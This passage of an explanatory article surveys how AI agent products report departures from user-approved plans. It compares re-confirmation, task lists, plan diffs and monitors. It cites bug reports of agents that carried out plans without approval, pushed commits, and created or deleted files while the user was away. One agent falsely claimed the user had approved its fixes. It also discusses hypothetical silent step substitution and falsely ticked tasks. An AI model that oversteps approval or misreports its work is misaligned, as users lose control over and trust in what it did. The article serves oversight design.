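# How AI agent products tell users that execution has departed from an approved plan

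## Approved plans and the ways agents depart from them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands or loading web pages. Coding agents work on a developer's files, browsing agents operate websites, and workflow agents move data between business applications. Many of these products write out the steps they intend to take and wait for the user to accept them. The approved plan is the steps the user accepts, sometimes along with particular sites, files or tools. Any difference between that plan and what the agent then does is a departure. Departures are often sensible, since the plan is written before the work starts and relies on guesses about what the agent will find. They still matter because the user agreed to a different course of action.

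### The agent loop

Coding agents from different companies run on much the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, a structured request to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

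Anthropic's developer documentation for the same loop in Claude Code gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first runs the test suite, and three tests fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its last turn is a short, text-only report of the fix. The sequence contains no plan, because the model chose each action after getting the result of the previous one.

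When an agent has a plan, the plan enters the loop as more text in the prompt. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of the programming agent SWE-agent and describes its plan as merely advisory, because the model decides each step locally, from its immediate context. As a run gets longer, error messages and file contents accumulate around the plan, and its influence may fade. Consistent with this explanation, repeating the plan to the model every five steps reduced violations in one experiment. The researchers wrote these plans into the agent's standing instructions and no user approved them, but the mechanism is the same for approved plans.

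An agent may also lose details of a plan approved at the start of a long session. A model can take in only so much text at once, and near that limit the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. If the plan was saved to a file, the agent can still reread it.

### What plan mode enforces

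In plan mode, an agent may investigate and write a plan but should change nothing until the user approves it. GitHub (2026) added the mode to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, in January 2026 and called it one of users' most requested features. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* announced a version built on read-only tools. Plans can be quite detailed; according to Salesforce's *Plan Mode*, the company's coding agent presents context, goals, an overall approach, numbered tasks with expected outcomes and file paths, and "non-goals", the things the plan will not touch.

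Products differ in how strictly they enforce the rule that planning "should change nothing", and Claude Code's enforcement has changed over time. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, examined the version current that December. He had expected plan mode to make the tools read-only, but the edit tool stayed available, and the model apparently used it to write the plan, an ordinary text file in a dedicated folder. The restriction on other edits came from the prompt, which told the model, with recurring reminders, not to make edits or run commands that would change the system. A user could get most of this by typing similar instructions, but Ronacher thought a user could not reproduce the approval screen at the end.

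According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now enforces the instruction to plan only by blocking edits until the user approves the plan. In a session started with the option to bypass permissions, the model still receives the instruction, but an edit it attempts goes through. xAI's *Plan Mode* documents different gaps in the company's coding agent, Grok Build. The software rejects every edit except to the plan file, but a shell command can still write to a file by redirecting its output, and the restriction does not extend to subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a version that also limits the shell to read-only commands.

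These mechanisms all operate before approval. Claude Code's approval screen lets the user start the work in a mode with few prompts, start it with a manual review of each edit, or keep planning. Either of the first two options ends plan mode and changes the permission setting for the whole session. In Snowflake's product, the Build button restores full tool access and attaches the plan file as context. Approval therefore lifts a general block on changes and permits well more than the changes listed in the plan. The plan remains as text for the model to read. The model may well follow an instruction to carry it out, but the software does not enforce the listed steps, much as it did not enforce the instruction not to edit in the version Ronacher examined.

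Engineers can build agents that are held to a plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that only receives its plan as context with executors, which are programs whose control flow follows a declared type of plan. One executor carries out a fixed plan without revising it. That would keep an agent to what the user approved, but the agent would ignore what it learns along the way. Another works one step at a time and rewrites the remaining steps when a result makes that necessary, so it could still follow steps that differ from those the user approved.

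### An example: the old schema

Suppose a developer maintains an API client, the code through which one program uses another company's online service. The provider publishes a schema, a machine-readable description of the requests the service accepts and the answers it returns. The developer asks an agent to bring the client up to date and approves four steps:

1. Read the client's code.
2. Fetch the provider's current schema.
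3. Edit the client to match.
4. Run the tests.

While reading the code, the agent finds an old schema in the project's repository. It uses that schema and never contacts the provider. It then edits the client and runs the tests, which pass.

The old schema may be identical to the current one, in which case the agent has avoided a download. If the provider has changed the service since, the client is now wrong. The tests may not reveal the error, for instance if they check the client against sample responses saved at the same time as the old schema. The developer cannot tell which is the case, and has no reason to ask unless told about the swap.

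The approved plan is easy to confuse with two other records of the work. The task list is a checklist that the agent keeps while it works. In Codex, according to Bolin's account of the prompt, the model updates this list by calling a tool named update_plan, as it would call any other tool. Because the model writes the list, it could tick off an item called "Get schema" after reading the old file. The tick would be accurate, but it could mislead a user into thinking the agent had followed the plan. The execution log is the harness's record of every tool call. For this job, it would show a read of the old schema file and no request to the provider.

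Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, base their study of 5,851 real coding sessions on the same point, that the agent writes its plans and its final report but not the log. In the 535 sessions that had both a task list and plans stated in prose, the two matched poorly, with agreement averaging 0.275 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They offer an innocent explanation, that agents usually write the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and state prose plans later, after reading the code, in terms of the next few steps. Users had not necessarily approved those prose plans, so the figure does not measure drift from approved ones. It is still a good reason not to take a fully ticked task list as proof that the agent kept to the plan the user read.

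### Dropped, added, reordered and substituted steps

*How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026), a paper about first-person videos of people carrying out practical procedures, treats errors as edits to a sequence, in which steps are dropped, added, replaced or reordered. These categories are also a convenient way to sort agents' departures from a plan. In the schema job, the agent replaced a step by using a local file instead of downloading one. It could also have dropped a step by editing the client without consulting any schema, added one by upgrading a library that nobody mentioned, or reordered the steps by editing first and fetching the schema afterwards to compare.

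The same paper has a fifth category, wrong execution, in which the right step happens but a detail is wrong, such as the object or instrument. Whether a departure counts as wrong execution or substitution depends on how the plan is worded. If step 2 had read "get the schema", using the old copy would count as doing the planned step from a poor source, or perhaps as no departure at all. When a plan is vague, fewer actions count as departures, so a user who approves it has less to hold the agent to.

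Liu and colleagues quantify the comparison with three scores, each measuring a different failing. Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. Order compliance takes the first occurrence of each phase, finds the longest series of them in the planned order, and divides its length by the number of planned phases. Phase fidelity divides the number of planned phases by the number of distinct phases either planned or observed, so it falls when the agent does unplanned kinds of work. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three.

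If each of the four approved steps counts as a phase, the schema job scores 3/4 on both phase compliance and order compliance. If reading the old schema counts as an unplanned kind of step, fidelity is 4/5 and the overall score is about 0.77. If it counts as part of step 1, because it also involves reading repository files, fidelity rises to 1 and the overall score to about 0.83. The substitution then gets the same scores as a plain omission. Substitution isn't scored separately, so whether it can be detected depends on how finely the scorer divides the work.

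Added steps are the hardest departures to identify. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied sessions with a median of 59 tool calls. The sessions with a recoverable plan had a median of six planned steps, so most calls had no step of their own. The researchers found that 87% of executed action types appeared in no stated plan, but they don't treat this as evidence of improvisation, because the plans were so much shorter than the executed sequences. Dropped steps are easier to count, and agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had stated. Liu and colleagues mark an agent down for work outside the planned phases, though they grant that such work isn't necessarily harmful. Oota and colleagues allow extra actions as long as all the planned steps happen in order. Their rule is more practical for a product that has to notify users, because if it reported every unplanned file read, those reports would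 make up most of its notifications. But the rule would also allow the unrequested library upgrade, which a developer would probably want to know about.

### Plan checks and risk checks

Agent products stop work for actions that could do harm. They use risk checks to test whether an action is dangerous enough to need permission. Even elaborate risk checks can miss a departure from the plan entirely, because detecting one would require comparing the work with what the user approved.

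According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default reads files, makes edits and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Under those settings, Codex could stop to ask permission for the fetch that the developer had already approved as step 2, yet it would not have to ask before reading the old schema, which the developer never approved.

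Claude Code's auto mode, the default on several of its subscription plans, works differently but has a similar result. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run and blocks such things as production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and anything that goes beyond the user's request. However, Anthropic exempts file reads and most edits in the working folder from this review, and the classifier's input leaves out file reads. The agent could therefore read the old schema and edit the client with no review of either action. A user can also state a limit in the chat, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that cross it. "Don't use the old schema" would not help in the same way, because the classifier's input doesn't include the read. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a fixed setting that blocks an action in every mode, but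 the developer would have had to know about the file in advance.

Asking the user to approve more actions does not reveal a skipped step, because a skipped step produces no tool call for a call-by-call check to examine. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer would get a prompt for the edit and probably another for the test command, both of which were in the plan, but no prompt about the missing fetch.

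Risk checks can cause departures from the plan. Anthropic notes that when the software or the user denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A developer who refuses the network request in step 2 out of caution may therefore lead the agent to use the old copy.

### What the developer would see

A departure that the product does not bring to the user's attention when it happens is a silent change. With no notice of any kind, the developer in the example gets an edited client and a set of passing tests. Four designs would each put a different line in front of the developer:

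- Re-confirmation, a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve a changed plan: "The repository already has an older schema. Use it instead of fetching the current one?"
- An updated task list, with no pause: the second item changes from "Fetch current schema" to "Use schema from repository" while the work goes on.
- A completion summary, the agent's final message about what it did: "Client updated, all tests pass. I used the schema in the repository and did not fetch the current one."
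- A monitor, a separate program or model that reads the agent's work and decides what to raise with the user: "Step 2 did not happen as approved. The agent sent no request to the provider."

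## The case for stopping to ask before changing the plan

Re-confirmation treats approval as consent to one course of action. In the schema example, the developer approved the fetch, not the use of an old copy, even if using the copy seems sensible to the agent. On this view, the agent has no authority to make the swap without asking.

Sometimes the developer only wants a working client and cares little how the agent builds it, so consent to the goal covers any reasonable means. But the product asked the developer to decide on a list of steps, and people may accept such a list because of a single item. The developer might know that the provider changed its service last week, and might have checked the plan for that fetch. The agent couldn't learn this from the repository, but a short question would let the developer use that knowledge in deciding whether to change the plan.

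Re-confirmation is also the only notice that holds an action back until the user answers. A task list can change on screen before the agent acts, but that prevents harm only if the user is watching and reacts in time. A completion summary arrives after the edits are finished. Late notice may be tolerable for files in a repository, because the developer can restore the earlier versions. But the user can't undo a sent email this way, and a commit pushed to a shared repository may affect colleagues before the user reads about it. Even reversible changes become harder to undo as later steps build on them.

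As a rough rule, asking is worthwhile when pL > c, where p is the probability that the user would refuse the change, L is the extra time lost if the user learns about it only afterwards, and c is the time needed to answer the question. Suppose the developer would refuse the old schema one time in ten, and repairing a client built on it takes two hours. Not asking then wastes 12 minutes on average, much more than the time needed to answer. For one more file read, p and L are both close to zero, and the question is a nuisance. Too many such questions also lead to approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts unread. Asking is therefore most justified for changes that a user might plausibly refuse, but the agent usually has to judge which those are.

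Pausing for a person's decision has wide support as a general practice. In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reviewed how several agent platforms handle oversight. They found that the platforms share a principle that an agent must be able to pause before a consequential action, present the matter to a person, and resume only on an explicit, recorded decision. A change of plan may not involve a consequential action, however. They also cite a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. An approved plan could count as a user-defined boundary, but only if the product treats it as one.

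### Claude in Chrome's promise not to deviate

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, does treat the plan that way in one of the three modes described in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In "Manually approve", formerly "Ask before acting", Claude writes a plan that names the websites it intends to use and its approach. The user can click "Approve plan", or click "Make changes" to reject it and give further instructions. Claude then works independently within the approved plan, but it needs separate approval for any other site, and Anthropic promises that it "will not deviate from the stated plan without requesting your permission first".

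The site list is easier to check than the approach. Suppose a user wants the current price of a water pump from two suppliers. The plan lists the suppliers' websites, and the approach is to take each price from the product page. If one site is down and Claude turns to a price-comparison site, a simple program can detect the change by comparing the new address with the list.

If Claude instead takes the price from an old announcement on the same supplier's site, a site check still passes because the address is on the list. Claude will ask the user only if the model detects that the announcement is not the product page in the plan and that the difference matters. Anthropic describes no separate mechanism that compares the work with the approach, so this half of the promise depends on the model's judgement. If the model doesn't detect the departure, Claude won't ask, and the run will look to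 the user as if it followed the plan.

Some of the later prompts come from risk checks unrelated to departures from the plan. Claude asks before sensitive actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information into a page, even after the user has approved the plan. It refuses to take some other actions, including making purchases and creating accounts.

Anthropic's summary of the mode also conflicts with its fuller description. According to the summary, Claude asks before each action, but in the fuller description one approval covers the plan and Claude asks again only about exceptions. A user who relied on the summary would expect many more prompts, and might think Claude was idle when it was clicking through an approved site.

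Anthropic makes its promise about deviation only for the manual mode, which users have to choose. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the extension's side panel starts in "Automatically approve" and then keeps whichever mode the user picks. In the automatic mode, Claude reviews each action for safety. If the review blocks an action, Claude either looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. In the third mode, "Skip all approvals", Claude acts without questions or automatic checks. For work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic advises users to watch closely or consider switching to the manual mode.

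### How an agent pauses and resumes

Stopping a program in the middle of a job and restarting it hours later takes some engineering. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, documents the process for its LangGraph framework, in which a job is a graph of nodes and each node is a piece of code. A developer could use it for the schema question as follows:

1. A node finds that the agent is about to use the old schema. It calls a function named interrupt and passes it the question for the user.
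2. LangGraph stops the node and saves the state of the job under an identifier, the thread ID.
3. The surrounding application receives the question and displays it.
4. LangGraph waits, with no time limit. LangChain recommends keeping the saved state in durable storage such as a database.
5. The user answers, and the application restarts the job with the answer and the same thread ID. A new ID would start an empty job.
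6. The code acts on the answer: it uses the old schema, returns to the approved fetch, follows an edited instruction or cancels the job.

When the user answers, LangGraph reruns the whole node from the beginning rather than resuming at the line where it stopped. This time, the call to `interrupt` returns that answer. Anything the node did before the question therefore happens twice. If it created a customer record, there may now be two. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the question or make them safe to repeat.

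A long wait also means the answer may refer to conditions that no longer hold. LangChain advises rechecking prices, stock levels or policies before acting on an approval. In the schema job, the provider might publish yet another version before the developer answers.

When a company approves jobs in a system outside the agent, LangChain recommends making a changed request a new job with its own approval, and warns against rewriting the original when the agent resumes. The argument for re-confirmation applies here too, because the approval covers only the request that the approver saw.

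LangGraph lets developers put an interrupt anywhere and make it depend on any condition, so an agent could pause whenever its next action didn't match the plan. But developers have to write the test for a mismatch themselves, and this is harder than adding the pause when the plan is less concrete than a list of sites.

### What triggers the pause in other products

Google's browsing agent also begins with a plan. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to review the plan and click "Start Task" if it is correct. It also warns that Gemini will choose which sites to use, so approving the plan does not set a fixed list of sites, unlike in Claude's manual mode. Google says Gemini restricts itself to websites and actions relevant to the task, but that standard is looser than the plan because it would allow the comparison site in the pump example.

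Once the task is running, Gemini "aims to ask" before taking risky actions: sending communications, modifying the user's data, submitting web forms, scheduling events or opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. It may also hand the browser back to the user to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Google doesn't list a change of plan as a reason to pause. The user can take over or stop the task at any time, but one "Stop" button may not end it. If Gemini Spark, another Google agent, is using auto browse and the user clicks "Stop" in the side panel, Gemini tries to work out how to continue. It may switch to a remote browser or another tool, or abandon the task. To cancel the task completely, the user has to click the "Stop" button in Spark's text box.

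Tools for building business workflows mostly pause a run when it reaches an action the developer has marked in advance. In OpenAI's example, a support agent has a tool that cancels orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval, and a run that tries to use it pauses until someone approves or rejects the call, whether or not the call was in a plan. As OpenAI's *Results and state* explains, the interrupted run returns the pending calls and a saved snapshot instead of a final answer, and the application passes the snapshot back after the decision.

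Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, has two kinds of pause. The simpler one is user confirmation, described in AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*. The developer enables it for particular actions, and the user can then confirm or deny each one before the agent takes it. AWS recommends the feature as a defence against prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains instructions to do something the user never wanted. The other kind of pause, return of control, gives the proposed call to the developer's application, which carries it out.

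AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares user confirmation with return of control, using the example of an assistant that books time off. Under user confirmation, an employee who has asked for three days can only accept or reject the request. Under return of control, the employee gets a form, notices that the leave starts on a Sunday and corrects the date. The agent checked the original three days against a balance of five, but it does not check again if the employee changes the figure to 100, so the company's own booking software has to reject the request. The same gap arises when a user revises an agent's plan, because checks on the old version do not cover the new one.

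Neither of Amazon's pauses depends on whether the plan has changed. In the worked example in AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*, a user asks what to do today, and the agent decides to look up the weather before suggesting activities. The agent hands the lookup to the application because the developer configured weather lookups that way. The user answers a question about location but does not have to approve the extra step. A developer could use the same handover to compare every call with an approved plan and ask the user about any mismatch, but would have to build the comparison.

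This service, now called Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic, closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, which suggests Amazon Bedrock AgentCore instead. With AgentCore, teams can place agents inside Step Functions, AWS's workflow product, and add human approval around the agent's part of the work. The workflow then pauses at a point the developer chose, whether or not the agent has departed from the plan.

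### Approval gates that failed

Pausing to ask protects the user only if the software waits for an answer. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, repeatedly failed to do this in the first half of 2026. *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code* describes a case in a February version, where a user left the agent's questions unanswered. When they timed out, the agent implemented the plan, although Cursor was still in plan mode, and tried to push changes to a database. Cursor's staff called it a known issue and possibly a regression, meaning an earlier fix had stopped working. The best workaround they could offer was to answer before the timeout.

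The user DevinBaillie investigated more carefully in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (2026), leaving eight sets of questions unanswered over about 15 hours in April's version of Cursor. Each time, the agent eventually received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". The waits ranged from 18 minutes to more than three hours, and in an earlier overnight session the message had arrived after about 44 seconds. At least once, it arrived while DevinBaillie was typing answers, which Cursor then discarded. Cursor uses the same wording for a deliberate skip, so the agent could not have distinguished a skip from a lack of reply.

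Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and explained that the question depended on an open connection. When the connection dropped after a period of inactivity, the software closed the question with an empty result and reported it as a skip. LangGraph avoids this failure by storing the question with the saved state, so the question stays pending if the connection is lost.

The fix took a while to arrive. In June, Dillon_Evertsen reported in *Agent bypassed a question screen and began modifying files* taking a phone call and finding about ten minutes later that the agent had started editing files, apparently following the option it had recommended. Staff promised a fix in version 3.8. But skizadi_yahoo then reported the same fault in version 3.9.8 in *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*, and staff replied that the fix had not yet reached the stable release. They added that a custom rule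 telling the agent to wait could not reliably help, because the software could lose the waiting state. Staff later told DevinBaillie that from version 3.10, the agent keeps waiting and the question stays open if the connection drops.

DevinBaillie had also asked for a separate message for timeouts. Cursor decided against it because a skip should now occur only when the user acts. The message would still have been a sensible second safeguard, since an agent that receives a false skip after a future regression will again be unable to recognise it. False skips matter most for people who aren't watching the agent. In Jeremy_Taylor's thread *Cursor Agent keeps skipping questions in plan mode*, another user describes managing several sessions at once and never wanting an agent to act on its own recommendation without confirmation.

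Other gates failed because the model misread a user's message as approval. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, Paul_Baumgarten reports typing "let's use it" about a heading for a plan document in Cursor, after which the agent carried out the whole plan. Staff could not reproduce the fault but later said an update had addressed it. In the thread *Gemini 3 Pro* on Google's developer forum, a user reports asking the agent whether it knew it had a browser helper for checking its changes. The agent started on the plan and stated that the user had approved the fixes. Another forum member called this typical and recommended typing "reply only, no changes".

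Approval can also carry over from an old plan to a new one. *Plan Mode keeps executing without planning*, a post on the same forum, describes a request for a new plan in a conversation that already contained one. The agent altered the old plan and immediately began to execute it without presenting the new version for review, which re-confirmation is supposed to prevent.

A similar confusion may lie behind *Agent Ignored PLAN Mode and Implemented Without User Approval*, issue 1176 in the public bug tracker for GitHub's Copilot CLI, filed by armaansood. In plan mode, the user asked the agent to investigate missing files. The agent wrote a plan, then edited three files, committed the changes and pushed them, although its instructions included the line "Do NOT start implementing unless the user explicitly asks". A plan file from an earlier task already existed, and armaansood suspected, plausibly,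 that the agent treated the request as a continuation of that task.

Another Copilot CLI user asked in plan mode for an analysis of whether an application's logs were reaching their destination. The agent found a real bug and fixed it without asking, and the change was in the main branch before the user noticed. The user agreed that the fix was technically correct but objected that the agent had not asked permission. In a later version, 0.0.412, GitHub added a dialog for reviewing and accepting plans, though the release note does not link it to either report.

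The most damaging case is described in *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, about a version of Cursor from November 2025. While the user was away, the agent carried out an unfinished plan, creating almost 50 files and deleting others. The conversation contained an instruction to implement the plan, but the user denied sending it. The report attributes the execution to a tool that marked the plan as confirmed, but the agent wrote that analysis itself, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Cursor's staff said they already knew of plans executing without confirmation and were working on the problem. Meanwhile, they advised saving work to version control often and using a separate branch.

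People post on such forums when something has gone wrong, so the reports don't show how often gates fail. Most concern the first approval, or a question during planning, rather than a change in the middle of the work. But a mid-task question could have the same faults if it used the same dialogs and free-text replies. Paul_Baumgarten suggested dealing with misread replies by blocking all edits until the user presses a button. A button press needs no interpretation, whereas a model has to decide whether "let's use it" refers to a heading or to the whole plan.

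## The case for updating the visible plan while work continues

An agent that stops at every change to the plan leaves the work idle until someone answers, and many changes are too minor to justify the wait. In the schema example, the agent might discover partway through that a generator program produces some of the client's code from the schema. It should then run the generator instead of editing those files by hand, because the next run would overwrite the edits. Few developers would want to be asked about this, but many would want to see the new step in the plan.

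Under this design, the agent updates the plan where the user can see it and keeps working. The user can check the plan at any time and step in if something looks wrong. This fits the earlier rule of thumb that a question is worthwhile when pL > c, because a revision on the screen takes no time from a user who isn't looking. The agent can therefore show even changes that the user would almost certainly accept. A user who is watching can also stop the agent before it has edited much, whereas a completion summary arrives after the work is done.

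An updated plan also lets users decide how closely to supervise, instead of leaving the agent to judge which changes deserve attention. A developer working on a payment system can follow every step, while one tidying an old test project can ignore the plan until the end.

For any of this to work, the change has to appear in the display. In current coding agents, it may not.

### How task lists work in coding agents

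In both Codex and Claude Code, the model writes the task list by calling the software's tools. The file *plan tool* (2025), from a copy of Codex's source code, defines an update as a list of steps, each pending, in progress or completed, plus an optional explanation. Steps have no identifying numbers and the update has no version number, so the model has to resend the whole list to mark one step completed.

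OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide to building custom interfaces for Codex, describes a notification with the same contents, which Codex sends whenever the agent shares or changes its plan. The plan the agent proposes in plan mode is a separate item, a block of text, so the approved plan and the task list are different objects even in the software.

In Codex's first terminal display, the code in *Initial planning tool (#1753)* added each plan update to the conversation as a new entry, so a user could scroll up to earlier lists. For runs without an interactive display, *[exec] add include-plan-tool flag and print it nicely (#3461)* prints the heading "Plan update", any explanation, and then the steps, each with a tick, arrow or dot showing its status. A reworded step looks the same as an original one.

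Claude Code's older list tool, TodoWrite, replaced the whole list on every call, according to Anthropic's migration advice. With the newer tools, the model edits one item at a time. TaskCreate adds an item, and TaskUpdate changes the item with a given ID. According to Anthropic's *todo tracking*, the model removes an item it no longer needs by setting its status to "deleted". Each change appears as a tool call in the message stream, which a developer's program can read. Anthropic's *interactive mode* explains that users at the terminal press Ctrl+T to show or hide the list, which shows up to five tasks at a time. The list remains when the software condenses a long conversation.

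Whole-list replacement may also become the rule in editors that display other companies' agents. The Agent Client Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to such editors. Its draft *agent plan* specification requires the agent to send every entry in each update and the editor to replace the current plan completely. Each entry has a description, a priority and a status, but no field for the previous description. An editor could keep a copy of the old plan, but it would have to work out the differences itself.

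### Lists that are off by default

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now leave the task list off in many sessions. Vaughan (2026), in *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI made Codex's plan tool opt-in at the end of August. The change reached users on September 1, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.152.0*. Unless the user turns the tool on in a settings file, the model cannot update the list. An approved plan then stays on display unchanged, with no steps ticked, and no error message explains why.

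In Claude Code, the list tools are available by default only on Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. On newer models, the list stays empty unless the user or developer opts in. Anthropic explains that these models keep track of multi-step work without a written list, and advises developers to turn the tools on only if their application reads the tool calls.

Vaughan gives a different reason for the change in Codex. Many teams connect Codex to an outside task tracker such as Linear or Jira, which gave the model two places to record progress. It sometimes updated only one or the other, so the plan panel and the team's board could disagree. In automated runs, nobody was reading the panel, but updating it still used tool calls and space in the prompt.

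These reasons concern the list as a working aid for the model. A model that can track its steps without a list may no longer need one, but the developer in the schema example still needs it to see whether the steps have changed. If a product keeps the list mainly to help the model, it may drop the list when the model improves, and users would lose their view of the plan.

Some products at least keep the approved text available. In Grok Build, a user can comment on individual lines of a plan before approving it and reopen the saved plan with the /view-plan command. GitHub's Copilot CLI shows the plan in a dedicated panel for the user to review before implementation starts. Codex offers to clear the conversation and implement the plan in a fresh session, and a fix in November 2026 made it pass the full approved plan to that session, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*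 (2026). A saved plan lets users check the work against what they approved, provided the agent hasn't rewritten the file since, but they have to do the checking themselves.

### How "fetch current schema" disappears

When the list is on, a departure can still vanish in an ordinary update. Suppose the agent in the schema job copies the approved steps into its task list, finds the old file while reading the client's code, and loads it. Its next update might look like this:

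| Approved plan | Task list at the start | Task list after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Read the client's code | Read client code (in progress) | Read client code (completed) |
| Fetch the provider's current schema | Fetch current schema (pending) | Load schema (completed) |
| Edit the client to match | Edit client (pending) | Edit client (in progress) |
| Run the tests | Run tests (pending) | Run tests (pending) |

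"Load schema" is accurate, and the list still has four items in the same order. But the new wording omits "fetch" and "current", the only hint that the agent was supposed to contact the provider, so a developer who opens the list at this point sees steady progress.

In Codex, this is a valid update even without an explanation. The model's instructions do call for a rationale when it changes plans mid-task, as shown in Docs.rs' *agcodex-core 0.1.0*, which reproduces the prompt from a program derived from Codex. But the model may treat "Load schema" as a shorter name for the same step, which leaves no change to explain. Because the steps have no IDs, the software can't determine whether the model reworded the second step or dropped it and added another.

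Claude Code's newer tools leave more evidence. If the model deleted the task "Fetch current schema" and created one called "Load schema", both calls would remain in the message stream. Whether anyone learns of the swap then depends on what the developer's program does with the stream. Anthropic's first sample program prints each new task's name without its ID, then prints only the ID and new status when a task changes. Someone reading the output could see that task 2 was gone without knowing it was the fetch. Anthropic points out this limitation, and its second sample program records the IDs.

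The agent might also load the old file and tick "Fetch current schema" without rewording the step. The tick would be false, but the wording would be the same, so a better display of changes to the list would not help. Only a comparison with the execution log would show that the agent never requested the current schema.

### Change notices, version histories and plan diffs

An inline change notice is a short message that appears in the conversation when the plan changes. Codex's explanation field can serve as one. A message such as "Using the schema already in the repository, so no download needed" would tell the developer what changed and why, and a comparison of two lists cannot supply the reason. The message would also appear where the developer is probably already reading. But the model writes both the notice and the list, so it has to recognise a departure before it can report it in either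 place. Later output also pushes the notice up the screen, and someone who returns after an hour may never scroll back to it.

A version history keeps every list, so the original wording survives whether or not the model reports the change. The necessary data often exists already. According to an unofficial reference for Claude Code's tools hosted on Mintlify, each TodoWrite call returned the list both before and after the update. A product could save these lists and let the user page through them. But an agent that updates its list after every step produces many versions that differ only by a tick, and a version in which a step was replaced looks much like the rest.

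A plan diff shows the user what was added, removed or altered between two versions of a plan. Developers already read code diffs every day, and their agents provide them. Claude Code has a panel that shows the added and removed lines in each file, and Codex sends connected programs a combined diff of all the files changed during a turn. When a plan changes, however, Codex sends only the latest list, so a program has to save the previous list and compare the two to produce a diff.

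A diff meant to reveal departures has to compare the current plan with the approved one, not with the previous update. Suppose the second step changes from "Fetch current schema" to "Get schema", and later to "Load schema from repository". Viewed one update at a time, the first change looks like an abbreviation and the second like added detail, but the final wording clearly names a different source from the approved step. In Codex, the approved plan is free text and the task list is a set of short entries, so a simple line-by-line comparison won't work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that task lists and prose plans match poorly, which suggests that such a comparison would also mark many harmless differences.

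Even with matching formats, a diff marks changes in wording, which are an imperfect sign of changes in the work. "Download the latest schema" and "Fetch current schema" share only one word but mean the same thing. If half the marks are rewordings like this, users will learn to ignore them. Giving each step a permanent ID and keeping its approved wording unless the work changes would make the remaining marks more informative, though the agent would still have to decide when the work had changed.

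### Magentic-UI's editable plan

The plan is more central in research prototypes than in the commercial coding agents. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Microsoft system in which a lead model, the Orchestrator, directs specialised agents for browsing the web, handling local files, and writing and running code. Each step in the plan has a title, details and an assigned agent. Users can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and work starts only when they press "Accept Plan" or type "accept".

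The user and the Orchestrator share this list, so the plan on screen is the one the Orchestrator follows. A progress bar shows how many steps are complete. Each step also appears as a banner with the agent's actions listed beneath it, next to a live view of the browser. When a step is complete, the software collapses its actions to save space, but the user can reopen them. The user can pause the work at any time, adjust later steps or take over the browser.

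In each round, the Orchestrator fills in what Mozannar and colleagues call a progress ledger, which records whether the plan needs revising, whether the current step is complete, and what instruction to give to which agent next. If the plan needs revising, the system returns to planning and asks the user to approve the new version (re-confirmation). Otherwise it continues working without asking the user.

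The outcome of the schema swap would therefore depend on one entry in the ledger. If the Orchestrator recorded that using the old file required a new plan, the developer could approve or refuse that plan. If it recorded the file as another way of completing "Fetch current schema", the step's title would stay the same and the progress bar would move forward. The action beneath the banner would show the local file until the step finished and the banner folded.

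This particular swap would leave a mismatch that software could detect, because the approved step would presumably name the web agent while the ledger would name the file agent. The execution procedure does not compare the two names, but adding that check would be simple, and it would not depend on the Orchestrator to detect the swap.

Mozannar and colleagues chose to interrupt users as little as possible, and the Orchestrator is instructed to try the other agents before asking a person for help. The system is therefore more likely to work around a problem than to ask about it, which makes a display that users can follow more necessary. Users can also run several tasks at once, and an indicator marks each session that needs their input. A change that requires no input presumably wouldn't trigger that indicator, so the user would have to open the right session to see it. Mozannar and colleagues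 acknowledge that the main limit on working this way is people's ability to oversee many agents.

### PLOVER's plan versions

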